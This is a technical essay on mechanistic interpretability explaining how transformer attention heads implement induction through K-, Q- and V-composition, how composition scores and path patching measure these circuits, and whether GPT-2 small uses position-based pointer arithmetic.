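# Q-composition, V-composition and other ways transformers implement induction

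## The induction task and the standard two-head circuit

Induction is a simple kind of pattern completion. When a token A is followed by a token B, and A appears again later in the text, the model predicts B next. Tokens are the units in which a model takes in text, such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The prediction uses only the context, so it works even for a pair that never occurred in the training data. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, learn this behaviour during ordinary training on next-token prediction. The standard explanation is a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. Other circuits can produce the same behaviour, but they differ in how their parts connect, especially in which part supplies the step from the earlier A to the B just after it.

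The running example is a sequence with A at position 3, B at position 4, C at position 5 and A again at position 9. The other positions hold unrelated tokens. Given the tokens through position 9, the model must predict B.

Real text is a poor test of this ability because a model can often get the right answer from statistics it learned in training. A model that has seen "Barack" followed by "Obama" many times in training can predict "Obama" without an earlier occurrence in the context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses repeated sequences of random tokens. Statistics about which token tends to follow which don't help there, so the model has to use the earlier occurrence.

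### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and keeps a running vector, the residual stream, at each position in the sequence. Each layer reads from the residual stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher predicted probability. The residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that it does no processing of its own. It also has many dimensions, so one layer can store "the token here is B" in some directions and another layer can store a different fact in others, with little interference.

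A standard layer has two components, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a feed-forward network). The MLP processes each position separately, so what it writes at position 9 depends only on the vector at position 9. Only attention moves information between positions. Induction requires moving the identity of B from position 4 to position 9, so every induction circuit in a transformer includes attention.

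Attention layers consist of several heads that work in parallel. From the residual stream $x_i$ at each position a head computes a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$, where the $W$s are matrices that the model learned in training. The query at the current position $i$ and the key at another position $j$ give a score, their dot product:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

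A causal mask restricts $j$ to positions up to and including $i$, so no position can receive information from later ones. A softmax then converts the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. These weights are the attention pattern, and "position 9 attends to position 4" means that $A_{9,4}$ is large. Finally the head adds up the values according to the weights and writes the result at position $i$:

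$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

(Both formulas leave out normalisation and a constant scaling factor.)

The four matrices matter only through two products, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues therefore split a head into a QK circuit, which determines which positions the head attends to, and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies from them. They justify the split with a thought experiment in which they run a model once to record all the attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns frozen. In an attention-only model with normalisation set aside, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, so where a head attends is separate from what it moves.

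Heads also need a way to tell positions apart. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that researchers still use heavily for this kind of work, uses absolute positional embeddings. The model has a vector for each position, which it adds to the token embedding at the input. Position 4 therefore starts as the sum of a vector for B and a vector for "4".

### Three ways for heads to compose

A head in the first layer reads only embeddings, while a head in a later layer also reads the outputs of earlier heads from the residual stream. Those outputs can enter the later head through its queries, keys or values.

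- In K-composition, an earlier head's output enters a later head's keys.
- In Q-composition, an earlier head's output enters a later head's queries.
- In V-composition, an earlier head's output enters a later head's values.

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it copies. Two heads joined by V-composition move information from one position to a second and then to a third. This amounts to one longer move, and Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to a longer move in this way. Elhage and colleagues also use the weights to estimate how strongly a later head can read what an earlier one writes. This estimate is called a composition score.

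A circuit for a different task uses both V-composition and Q-composition. When a sentence mentions two people, one of them twice, GPT-2 small can complete it with the name that occurred once. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes part of the circuit. A duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to other occurrences of the same token, writes information that enters the values of a later "inhibition" head (V-composition). A third head copies a name to the output. The inhibition head's output enters this third head's queries (Q-composition) and steers it away from the repeated name.

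### The textbook circuit, step by step

The standard circuit for induction uses K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head.

The first head, the previous-token head, attends from every position to the one just before it and copies the identity of the token there. Its QK circuit uses only positional information, giving a high score to each pair of positions $i$ and $i-1$. At position 4, for example, the head attends to position 3 and writes that the previous token was A. It copies each token this way whether or not that token appears again later.

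This copy of A looks different from an ordinary A. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes et al., 2023) describes the OV circuit of the previous-token head as a remapping that takes the embedding of A to a new vector nearly orthogonal to the original. This difference lets the residual stream at position 4 hold both "token: B" and "previous token: A", and a later head can read either one without picking up the other.

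| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Match with a query for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | the token at position 2 | no |
| 4 | B | A | yes |
| 5 | C | B | no |
| 9 | A | the token at position 8 | no |

The induction head is in a later layer. Its query at position 9 comes from the embedding of the current token, A. Its keys come mainly from the previous-token head's output rather than from each token's own embedding. The query therefore matches the key at position 4, the only position whose previous token was A, and the head attends there. Its OV circuit then reads the embedding of B, which is also stored at position 4, and writes it to position 9 in a form that raises the logit of B.

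When the current token has not occurred before, no key matches. Elhage and colleagues found that the induction heads in their small model then attend to the first token of the sequence and do nothing. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) reports much the same in GPT-2 small when the model is given the same random sequence twice in a row. The model's strongest matching head attended mostly to the beginning-of-sequence token during the first copy, and during the second it attended mostly to the token that had followed the current one in the first.

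The algebra makes clear what K-composition contributes. Write $e_i$ for the embedding at position $i$ and $h_i$ for what the earlier head added there. The later head reads $e_i + h_i$, so its score from position 9 to position $j$ expands into four terms:

$$s_{9j} = e_9^\top W_{QK}\, e_j \;+\; e_9^\top W_{QK}\, h_j \;+\; h_9^\top W_{QK}\, e_j \;+\; h_9^\top W_{QK}\, h_j$$

The term with $e_9$ and $e_j$ involves no composition. If $W_{QK}$ matches identical tokens, this term is large at positions 3 and 9, which doesn't help predict B. The term with $e_9$ and $h_j$ is K-composition. It compares the current token with the token before position $j$, and it is large at position 4. The term with $h_9$ and $e_j$ is Q-composition, and the term with $h_9$ and $h_j$ combines Q- and K-composition. The minimal induction head of Elhage and colleagues needs only the K-composition term.

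That term is natural for an ordinary language model, which has access to the current token and can build a query directly from its embedding. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) contrasts this with masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks. In those models, the position to predict holds only a mask symbol, so an earlier head has to help build the query.

A single standard attention layer has only the term without composition. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is not enough because B and the second A share no information at the start, so nothing marks position 4 as the right place to attend until an earlier layer has copied A there. A one-layer model can still attend from A to tokens that often follow A in the training data, which helps with familiar pairs but fails with arbitrary ones. Bietti and colleagues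 tested both depths on character sequences in which certain trigger characters were always followed by the same output character within a sequence, with the outputs drawn afresh for each sequence. After the first occurrence of a pair, a two-layer transformer predicted the output with over 99% accuracy when the triggers stayed the same across sequences, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

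### Evidence that trained models contain this circuit

In small models, the standard circuit can more or less be read from the weights. Muşat and colleagues trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLPs, to recall which label went with each item in a list. They expressed the weights in terms of individual tokens and positions. The first layer's QK circuit had its large entries just off the diagonal of the position-by-position block, so each position attended to the one before it. The second layer matched the current token against the token that the first layer had retrieved. In a further simplified version of the model, 19 numbers were enough to describe the weights throughout training, and only three ended up large, one each for attending to the previous position, the match and the output. Training those three alone gave nearly the same learning curve, which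 is good evidence that the circuit needs nothing else, at least on this task.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports the same division of labour on another synthetic task. Previous-token heads formed in the first layer and induction heads in the second, both when the loss dropped. Single-layer models failed at the task.

For larger models trained on real text, the evidence is less direct. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed the previous-token heads from Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and measured how often the top prediction was correct on synthetic induction. Accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia with 8 heads removed, and from 1.00% to zero in OLMo with 9 removed. Removing matched random heads did not lower accuracy (4.40% and 2.20%). This control supports the result, but the baselines are so low that there was very little performance to lose. The experiment also can't show whether the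 output of the previous-token heads enters later heads through their keys, because induction would fail in the same way if the output entered by another route.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces a small model that predicts the next state in a sequence from earlier transitions. As in the standard circuit, the first attention layer gathered the current and previous states at each position. Its output then passed through the first MLP, which fed both the queries and the keys of the second attention layer, instead of going directly to the keys. The two-head diagram would therefore summarize what this model computes fairly well but misdescribe how its parts connect.

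### The one-position shift

Matching the second A to the earlier A leads to position 3, but the answer is at position 4, so every induction circuit needs a way to shift by one position.

The textbook circuit applies the shift through the keys. The previous-token head copies the label A from position 3 to position 4, so the induction head attends to position 4 by matching labels alone.

The earlier head's output can also enter the induction head through the query. Ji-An and colleagues describe such a circuit alongside the standard one. A duplicate-token head attends from position 9 back to position 3 and copies the position vector from there, not the token. The induction head then uses that vector as a query for the next position, 4, a method known as pointer arithmetic. A query can also carry a neighbouring token instead of a position, as in the masked diffusion models.

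Transformers can also implement induction through the values. If an earlier head has already copied B to another position, a later head can attend there instead of to position 4. The causal mask rules out position 3 because it comes before B. The architecture can also build the shift into attention itself by comparing the query with the key from one position and copying the value from the next, in which case no earlier head is needed.

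The name "induction head" doesn't specify which of these circuits a model uses. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens, because weights are hard to analyse in large models with MLPs. Attention patterns don't distinguish the circuits either, because the induction head attends from position 9 to position 4 and copies B whether the shift is in the keys or in the query. Telling the circuits apart requires examining the weights, or interfering with the earlier heads and tracing which input of the induction head changes.

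## How composition is measured, and what the two-layer model showed

These differences are easier to look for in the weights, because examining weights requires no input text. Elhage and colleagues measured whether one head feeds another using three numbers for each pair of heads, one for each input of the later head. They computed these for a small two-layer model, and the result is a large part of why people associate induction with K-composition. However, a software bug affected that result, and the model's design had ruled out one of the alternatives before training began.

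### The three composition scores

A later head can use an earlier head's output only if its own matrices respond to the directions in which the earlier head writes. Multiplying the two heads' matrices tests this, because the product is zero when the later head ignores those directions. With (1) for the earlier head and (2) for the later one, the scores are:

$$\text{K-score} = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}$$

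$$\text{Q-score} = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)\top}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}$$

$$\text{V-score} = \frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{(2)}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert M\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. Dividing by the norms of the two factors keeps each score between 0 and 1, so a head doesn't score highly just because its weights are large. The transpose in the Q-score comes from the attention formula $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$, where the query side is on the left and the key side on the right.

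A small example shows how the scores separate. Let $a$ and $p$ be unit vectors at right angles, where $a$ stands for "the token here is A" and $p$ for "the previous token was A". A previous-token head that reads $a$ and writes $p$ has $W_{OV}^{(1)} = p\,a^\top$. An induction head whose query reads $a$ and whose key reads $p$ has $W_{QK}^{(2)} = a\,p^\top$. Both matrices have norm 1, and the products are:

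$$W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} = a\,(p^\top p)\,a^\top = a\,a^\top, \qquad W_{QK}^{(2)\top} W_{OV}^{(1)} = p\,(a^\top p)\,a^\top = 0$$

The K-score is therefore 1 and the Q-score is 0. The earlier head writes only in direction $p$, and the later head responds to $p$ in its keys but not in its queries. If the earlier head's output arrived on the query side, it would not affect where the later head attends.

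Real heads score much lower than this because they use many directions at once. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) rewrite the squared score as, in effect, a weighted average of the squared cosines between the directions the earlier head writes and the directions the later head reads. The directions each head uses most strongly get the most weight. In GPT-2 small, each head has 64 dimensions and the residual stream has 768. Two such heads that overlap perfectly and use all 64 directions equally would score only $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. Two randomly oriented heads would typically score about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$.

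A raw composition score means little without a baseline, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. Zero on their diagram means no more composition than expected by chance. They note that most heads compose much less than random matrices would.

### The two-layer diagram and its correction

The model Elhage and colleagues studied had two attention layers and no MLPs. In the original diagram, one first-layer head fed the keys of several second-layer heads, and those second-layer heads were the induction heads. The first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and to a lesser extent to the current token and the one two back. The researchers reported no significant Q- or V-composition, and in a separate test with frozen attention patterns they also found that V-composition contributed little. Most heads were not involved in any substantial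 composition. Elhage and colleagues described this structure as common in small two-layer models, though not universal.

Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later explained that the diagram was wrong. The team had written a library to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices. Some properties of a matrix product, such as its trace, stay the same when the factors swap places, and the library used this as a shortcut. It also used the shortcut for the Frobenius norm, which does change. For K-composition the intended numerator was

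$$\lVert W_Q^{(2)\top} W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)}\rVert_F$$

and the library computed quantities such as

$$\lVert W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} W_Q^{(2)\top}\rVert_F$$

In the example above, suppose the earlier head instead reads an unrelated direction $b$, at right angles to $a$, and still writes $p$. The later head's keys still respond to $p$, so the correct K-score is still 1. The faulty version multiplies $p^\top p$ by $b^\top a$, which gives 0. The faulty score is large only if the earlier head writes where the later head's keys read and also copies the kind of information that the later head's query contains. An induction circuit meets both conditions because it compares A with a copy of A, so the bug made induction stand out and hid other kinds of composition.

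In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but the diagram shows more composition besides it. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues had already seen heads that look further back in other two-layer models, and presumed that these let an induction head match more than one token. If the text contains X A B and later X A, the induction head could match on both X and A.

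The written correction doesn't revisit the claim that Q-composition was negligible. That claim rested on the faulty calculation, so I would give it less weight than the claim about V-composition, which the frozen-attention test supports.

### Position vectors stayed out of the residual stream

The two-layer model adds position vectors only to the inputs of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so the residual stream and the values never contain them. A previous-token head can still form because the position vectors are sinusoidal. Moving by one position is equivalent to rotating the vector, and a head can learn that rotation in $W_{QK}$.

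No head can copy a position, because the values contain no position vector. Elhage and colleagues state that this rules out pointer arithmetic.

The two-layer result is good evidence that a small model builds K-composition when pointer arithmetic is impossible. It doesn't show which circuit the same model would have learned with absolute positional embeddings, as in GPT-2. The design also didn't completely rule out Q-composition, because queries could still carry information about other tokens.

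### What weight scores miss

Even a correct score measures only the strength of a possible connection. A large matrix product could make a head attend to matching tokens or avoid them. To find out which, Elhage and colleagues expanded the K-composition term into a matrix that compares tokens with each other. Its eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, as one would expect if tokens match copies of themselves.

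The score also doesn't account for real inputs. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix equals the average squared length of its output when the inputs are spread evenly over all directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that vectors in a trained transformer are not spread evenly, so two heads can score highly because of a direction that rarely occurs with ordinary text. They also object that a few strong directions can dominate the score, and that it changes substantially under preprocessing that simplifies the weights without changing the model's output.

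Their replacement, the projection kernel, ignores strength and compares only the subspaces. It adds up the squared cosines of the angles between the subspace the earlier head writes to and the subspace the later head reads from:

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

For heads of dimension $m = 64$, the kernel ranges from 0 to 64. It equals 10 if the two subspaces share exactly ten axes and are otherwise at right angles. In another two-layer attention-only model, the kernel for keys was large for only two pairs of heads, each linking one of the top two previous-token heads to the top induction head. The composition score was clearly high for only one of these pairs, and it was also relatively high for many other pairs.

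In GPT-2 small, the two measures agree well across all pairs of heads, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. A researcher would pick out these pairs as likely circuits, so the choice of measure matters a lot.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested both measures by how well they ranked heads with known roles in the name-completion task. The kernel did better than the other measure for queries, keys and values, but two general-purpose similarity measures beat it for values. Earlier experiments had reported connections into the keys of the inhibition heads, and the kernel gave some of these low scores, so a low score is weak evidence that two heads don't compose.

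Another way to deal with uneven inputs is to weight the comparison by data. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does this with a cosine similarity between the matrices that describe what different heads read or write, again compared with a random-matrix baseline. This measures whether two heads share a subspace, not whether one feeds the other.

None of these measures follows a path through an MLP. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, which studies a six-layer model that finds paths in trees. They expanded the weights of the second layer's head, including the first MLP explicitly, and found K-composition. In later layers, heads composed through MLPs, which made the same analysis intractable, so they used causal scrubbing instead. This method replaces a head's output with its output on a different input that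 their hypothesis treats as equivalent. Performance stayed close to its original level on the paths their hypothesis covered.

### Ablation and path patching

The simplest causal check is to ablate an earlier head, by removing its output or replacing it with something uninformative. If induction then fails, the model depended on that head, but the result doesn't show where the head's output went. The same limit applies to the removal of previous-token heads from Pythia and OLMo.

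The result also depends on what replaces a head's original input. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. When they corrupted one head's input with noise, the rate fell to 82.5%. When they instead gave the head the activations it would have had for a different number, the rate was 88.0%. They speculate that the head helps the model recognise that the token is a number, which noise would disrupt but a different number would not.

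Path patching changes what one head receives from another and leaves everything else alone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues (2022) with the first version and generalise it to any set of paths through a model. In the running example, a test for K-composition would work like this:

1. Run the model on the original sequence, with A at positions 3 and 9.
2. Run it again with a different token, X, at position 3, and save what the previous-token head writes at position 4. It now records X.
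3. Return to the original sequence and put the saved output into the induction head's key at position 4, while its queries, its values and all other components keep their original inputs.

If the standard circuit is responsible, attention from position 9 to position 4 should drop sharply. Putting the saved output into the value at position 4 should make little difference. Testing a circuit that works through the query requires patching the query at position 9, using an altered sequence that changes what the earlier head writes there.

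The method can also be used to patch every path except those in a proposed circuit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this with a two-layer attention-only model trained on web text. Their model, like that of Elhage and colleagues, added positional information only to queries and keys. They identified one previous-token head and two induction heads, and measured how much the loss on each token changed. On their scale, 100% means no change on any token, and 0% means a change as large as the one caused by patching everything that passes through the induction heads.

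| Input to the induction heads | Paths kept in the minimal circuit | Explained | Paths kept after the first revision | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | B, directly from its embedding | 64.1% | also B through first-layer heads | 86.2% |
| Query | the second A, directly from its embedding | 48.7% | also the second A through first-layer heads | 72.6% |
| Key | all paths through the previous-token head | about 53% | the token before B, through any first-layer head | 55.8% |
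| All three | | 28.2% | | 48.6% |

The minimal circuit explained only 28.2% of the effect. Much of the shortfall came from first-layer heads that attend to their own position and pass on a transformed copy of the token there. A copy that enters a query counts as Q-composition, but it contains only the current token and doesn't supply the shift from A to B. So a high Q-score alone isn't evidence that a model has a different induction circuit.

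Letting the queries and keys depend on about three recent tokens raised the figure to 55.2%. One first-layer head in this model attends to several recent tokens, much like the one in the corrected diagram. The last revision raised the figure to 73.5% by accounting for the fact that one induction head also copies earlier tokens that tend to recur, whether or not the preceding token matches.

These percentages cover everything the two heads do on web text, so they understate how well the account fits induction itself. Before the last revision, the unexplained change in loss was 0.219 on tokens where induction helps, against a baseline of 0.907. On tokens that merely repeat something earlier in the text, it was 0.777, against a baseline of 1.444.

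*The Same But Different* (2024) calls path patching the most standard technique in the field, but notes that on its own it only identifies important heads. Researchers still have to work out what those heads compute. The results also apply only to the kind of text tested, and a circuit that passes may not be the only one at work. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components. Any majority reproduces the outcome, so a circuit can pass the test even if it leaves out the other components. The same problem would arise in a model with two induction circuits if either could produce B without the other.

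## Queries that carry a position: pointer arithmetic

Olsson and colleagues attribute induction in their own models mainly to the standard circuit, but report evidence that GPT-2 also has a second one. In this circuit, called pointer arithmetic, the induction head's query carries a position copied from the earlier A.

### The circuit step by step

With GPT-2's absolute positional embeddings, position 3 starts as A plus "3" and position 4 as B plus "4". The circuit then works as follows:

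1. At position 9, the duplicate-token head builds its query from the embedding of A. The query matches the key at position 3, where the token is also A.
2. The head's OV circuit copies the position vector from position 3. The residual stream at position 9 now contains "3" as well as A and "9".
3. The induction head, in a later layer, reads the "3" into its query, and its QK weights turn "3" into "4".
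4. The key at position 4 contains "4", so the head attends there.
5. The head's OV circuit copies B to position 9 and raises its logit.

In the standard circuit, position 4 already holds a record of A before the second A appears. With pointer arithmetic, the keys use only the original position vectors, and all the information about the match is at position 9. This corresponds to the term with $h_9$ and $e_j$ in the earlier four-term expansion of the attention score.

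The simplest position vector that allows this is a point on a circle:

$$p_i = (\cos wi,\ \sin wi)$$

Each step to the next position moves the point by the angle $w$, its frequency. A rotation by $w$ therefore turns any position vector into the next one:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix}\cos w & -\sin w\\ \sin w & \cos w\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R\,p_i = p_{i+1}$$

The same matrix works at every position, so the induction head has to learn "add one" only once. If the duplicate-token head delivers exactly $p_3$, the score from position 9 to position $j$ is

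$$s_{9j} = (R\,p_3)^\top p_j = p_4^\top p_j = \cos\big(w(j-4)\big)$$

This is largest at $j = 4$. Rotating by $2w$ would move the maximum to C at position 5, and not rotating would leave it at the earlier A.

Position 9 contains its own position vector, $p_9$. If the duplicate-token head wrote $p_3$ in the same directions, the induction head would read the sum of the vectors and could not separate the two. The duplicate-token head therefore needs to write its copy in a separate subspace, much as the previous-token head writes "previous token: A" in different directions from an ordinary A. Olsson and colleagues likewise describe the earlier head as copying the position vector "into a subspace in the present token".

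With separate subspaces, the composition scores are the reverse of those for the standard circuit. The K-score is 0 because the induction head's keys read only the original position vectors. The Q-score is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, the maximum for two heads that use two directions equally.

### One frequency is too blunt

Suppose $w$ is 22.5 degrees, so that the points go once around the circle every 16 positions. Position 4 then scores 1, but positions 3 and 5 both score $\cos 22.5° \approx 0.92$. Attention depends on the differences between scores, and a difference of 0.08 has little effect. To give position 4 ten times the attention of either neighbour, the head would need weights large enough to multiply all the scores by about 30, which would also amplify any noise in the query.

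Changing the frequency doesn't solve the problem. A larger angle between positions separates neighbours better but makes the scores repeat sooner. Even at 22.5 degrees, position 20 would score as high as position 4. Giving each of GPT-2's 1,024 positions a different, equally spaced point on the circle would require steps of about 0.35 degrees, and the neighbours of the right position would then score 0.99998.

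Several frequencies together can single out position 4, which one frequency cannot do. Each position gets four points, on circles with steps of 22.5, 67.5, 112.5 and 157.5 degrees. The induction head rotates each point by its circle's step and averages the four scores. Position 4 still scores 1. At position 5 the four cosines are 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, which cancel. The cosines also cancel at all the other positions in the running example, so an eight-dimensional code is enough.

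This code still repeats after 16 positions. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) describes a construction that instead uses several prime periods and stores a rotating vector for each to encode position. With periods of 3, 5 and 7, for example, the code repeats only after 105 positions. The construction relies on a special kind of attention head that rotates its values, so it shows what such a code can do but isn't evidence of what GPT-2 has learned.

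### The current token matches itself

The bigger difficulty is in the first step. The duplicate-token head also matches the current token, because the causal mask allows position 9 to attend to itself. If the head divides its attention equally between positions 3 and 9, it writes

$$h_9 = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_3 + p_9)$$

and the induction head's query becomes the average of $p_4$ and $p_{10}$. With a single frequency of 22.5 degrees, the scores are

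$$s_{9j} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\big(w(j-4)\big) + \cos\big(w(j-10)\big)\Big] = \cos(3w)\,\cos\big(w(j-7)\big)$$

Position 9 scores about 0.27 and position 4 about 0.15. Position 7 scores highest, at 0.38, though it is unrelated to either occurrence of A. This happens because position 7 is halfway between 4 and 10, and averaging two points on a circle gives a vector that points midway between them.

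| Position | Token | One frequency, only position 3 copied | One frequency, 3 and 9 averaged | Four frequencies, 3 and 9 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | other | 0.38 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 2 | other | 0.71 | −0.15 | −0.50 |
| 3 | A | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 5 | C | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 6 | other | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 7 | other | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 8 | other | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
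| 9 | A | −0.38 | 0.27 | 0 |

The last column shows one remedy. With four frequencies the two pointers no longer blur into each other. One leads to position 4 and the other to position 10, which is in the future, so the causal mask makes the second pointer harmless. The self-match still costs half the score at position 4, but no other position comes close. (The −0.50 at position 2 arises because all four circles reverse sign over eight steps.)

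Another remedy is subtraction. The original $p_9$ is still in the residual stream, so the induction head can read it with a negative weight. Subtracting $\tfrac12 p_9$ leaves exactly $\tfrac12 p_3$, and the scores are then half those in the first column. But the induction head's weights are fixed, while the right amount to subtract depends on the text. With $n$ earlier occurrences and equal attention, the self-match has a weight of $1/(n+1)$, so that is the fraction of the original position to subtract.

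Subtracting all of $p_9$ helps when the current token is new. The duplicate-token head can then match only the current position, so it writes $p_9$, the subtraction cancels it, and the induction head receives no pointer. Without the subtraction, the pointer would direct a single-frequency head towards position 10, and the head would attend mostly to the current token. But when there is an earlier occurrence, full subtraction subtracts too much. In the running example it leaves $\tfrac12(p_3 - p_9)$, which with one frequency gives position 3 a score of 0.92 and position 4 only 0.85. Full subtraction therefore also needs more frequencies, and more than the four above, which would leave positions 2 and 4 tied.

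The duplicate-token head's QK circuit could also remove the self-match before it reaches the output, by lowering the score wherever the query and key have the same position vector. If nearby positions have similar vectors, though, this would also suppress matches a few tokens back.

### Several earlier occurrences

The same averaging happens when A has occurred more than once. If A is at positions 3 and 7, the query is the average of $p_4$ and $p_8$, ignoring the self-match. With one frequency of 22.5 degrees, positions 4 and 8 score 0.50, but position 6 scores 0.71 even though the token before it isn't A. With the four frequencies, positions 4 and 8 score 0.50 and the rest score 0, so the head divides its attention between the two tokens that followed A.

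The standard circuit also divides its attention in this situation, but its scores don't shrink, because each position after an A has its own label that fully matches the query. In pointer arithmetic, the duplicate-token head's softmax has already divided the pointer among the matches. With nine earlier occurrences and a self-match, each correct position scores only 0.1. Pointer arithmetic should therefore work best for tokens that have occurred once or twice before, and badly for common words and punctuation, unless the duplicate-token head attends more to some occurrences than others.

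### What GPT-2 contains

Olsson and colleagues describe the two heads and the rotation in one short paragraph. They give no measurements and don't say which heads or which size of GPT-2 they examined. Their own models could not have learned the circuit because those models, like the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, kept position vectors out of the residual stream.

The first half of the circuit is easy to find in GPT-2 small. Three heads in its first layer behave as duplicate-token heads. (The labels below give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.)

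| Head | Attention to identical tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Mostly to nearby copies, with an exponential decay as the distance grows |
| 0.5 | Roughly equal over all copies, with a slight decay; different for some common tokens such as full stops, commas and "and" |
| 0.10 | About a quarter of its attention goes to repeats, again mostly nearby ones |

All three read the sum of token embedding and position vector. Because every token that such a head attends to is the same, the token parts of the values add up to a single copy of the token's embedding, while the position parts differ and average out. To a good approximation, heads 0.1 and 0.5 therefore pass on

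$$\text{scale} \times \Big(\text{embedding of the token} + \sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j\Big)$$

after multiplication by their OV matrices. The scale comes from the layer's normalisation. The second term is a weighted average of the positions where the token has occurred, including the current one.

The self-match therefore occurs in GPT-2 small. When a token occurs at positions 200 and 500, head 0.5 at position 500 attends about equally to both and writes roughly the average of their position vectors. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 give more weight to recent copies, which would reduce the blur from distant occurrences but not from the current position, since that is the nearest copy. Some neurons in the first MLP, which comes after these heads, respond to the position information in head 0.5's output.

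The second half of the circuit requires a position code that a head can shift by one. GPT-2 small's 1,024 learned position vectors form a helix in their three main directions. Moving one position along the helix means rotating by a fixed angle and taking a small step along the axis. A query matrix can perform the rotation and a constant term can supply the step, so the helix is suited to pointer arithmetic.

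The helix also separates neighbouring positions poorly, because their points on it are close together. GPT-2 small's early previous-token heads have the same problem and get around it with the help of the causal mask. Their queries point along the helix, not at one point on it, so later positions score higher than earlier ones. The mask removes everything after the current position, and the heads give lower scores to tokens that match the current one, which removes the current position too. The previous position then has the highest remaining score.

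An induction head can't use this trick, because its target is in the middle of the sequence. In the running example, positions 5 to 9 come after B, and the mask lets the head attend to all of them. The head would need finer detail in the position vectors, perhaps in directions outside the three that show the helix.

The position code also changes between layers. By layer 2 of GPT-2 small, it forms a different helix, in a subspace tilted 8 to 10 degrees from the original. A duplicate-token head in the first layer copies the original position vectors, but an induction head in the middle of the network compares them with keys that also contain the later version. The query weights would have to convert between the two versions and add one to the position, which a linear map could do.

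### Interventions on GPT-2 small

An experiment on GPT-2 small makes it less likely that the model performs induction mainly through pointer arithmetic. The experiment replaces the position vectors with averages over groups of neighbouring positions, so that, for example, ten positions in a row have identical vectors. Pointers from the first layer should then fail, because first-layer heads have no other source of position information and can no longer distinguish position 3 from position 4. Yet on a prompt that requires copying an earlier word, the model still predicts the right word with over 99% probability. Its performance begins to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100 positions.

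The main previous-token heads keep working under the same change because earlier layers rebuild information about order from the causal mask, so the standard circuit could still produce the answer. A pointer circuit might also work if a later head copied the rebuilt position information. The result shows that the model could copy on that prompt without precise pointers from heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10, but not whether those pointers contribute when they are available.

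The other intervention changes where head 4.11, GPT-2 small's sharpest previous-token head, attends. On a prompt where the model should predict "turtle" after "ninja", the change makes the head mark "pirate", instead of "turtle", as the token that follows "ninja". With the head's output also doubled, the probability of "pirate" rises to 65% and that of "turtle" falls from 99% to 26%. We would expect this from the standard circuit, because its induction heads attend to whichever token is marked as following "ninja" and predict that token.

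Without the doubling, the prediction barely changes, probably because other previous-token heads still supply the correct label. But a pointer circuit running alongside them would also leave it nearly unchanged, and one prompt with an artificially strong head isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

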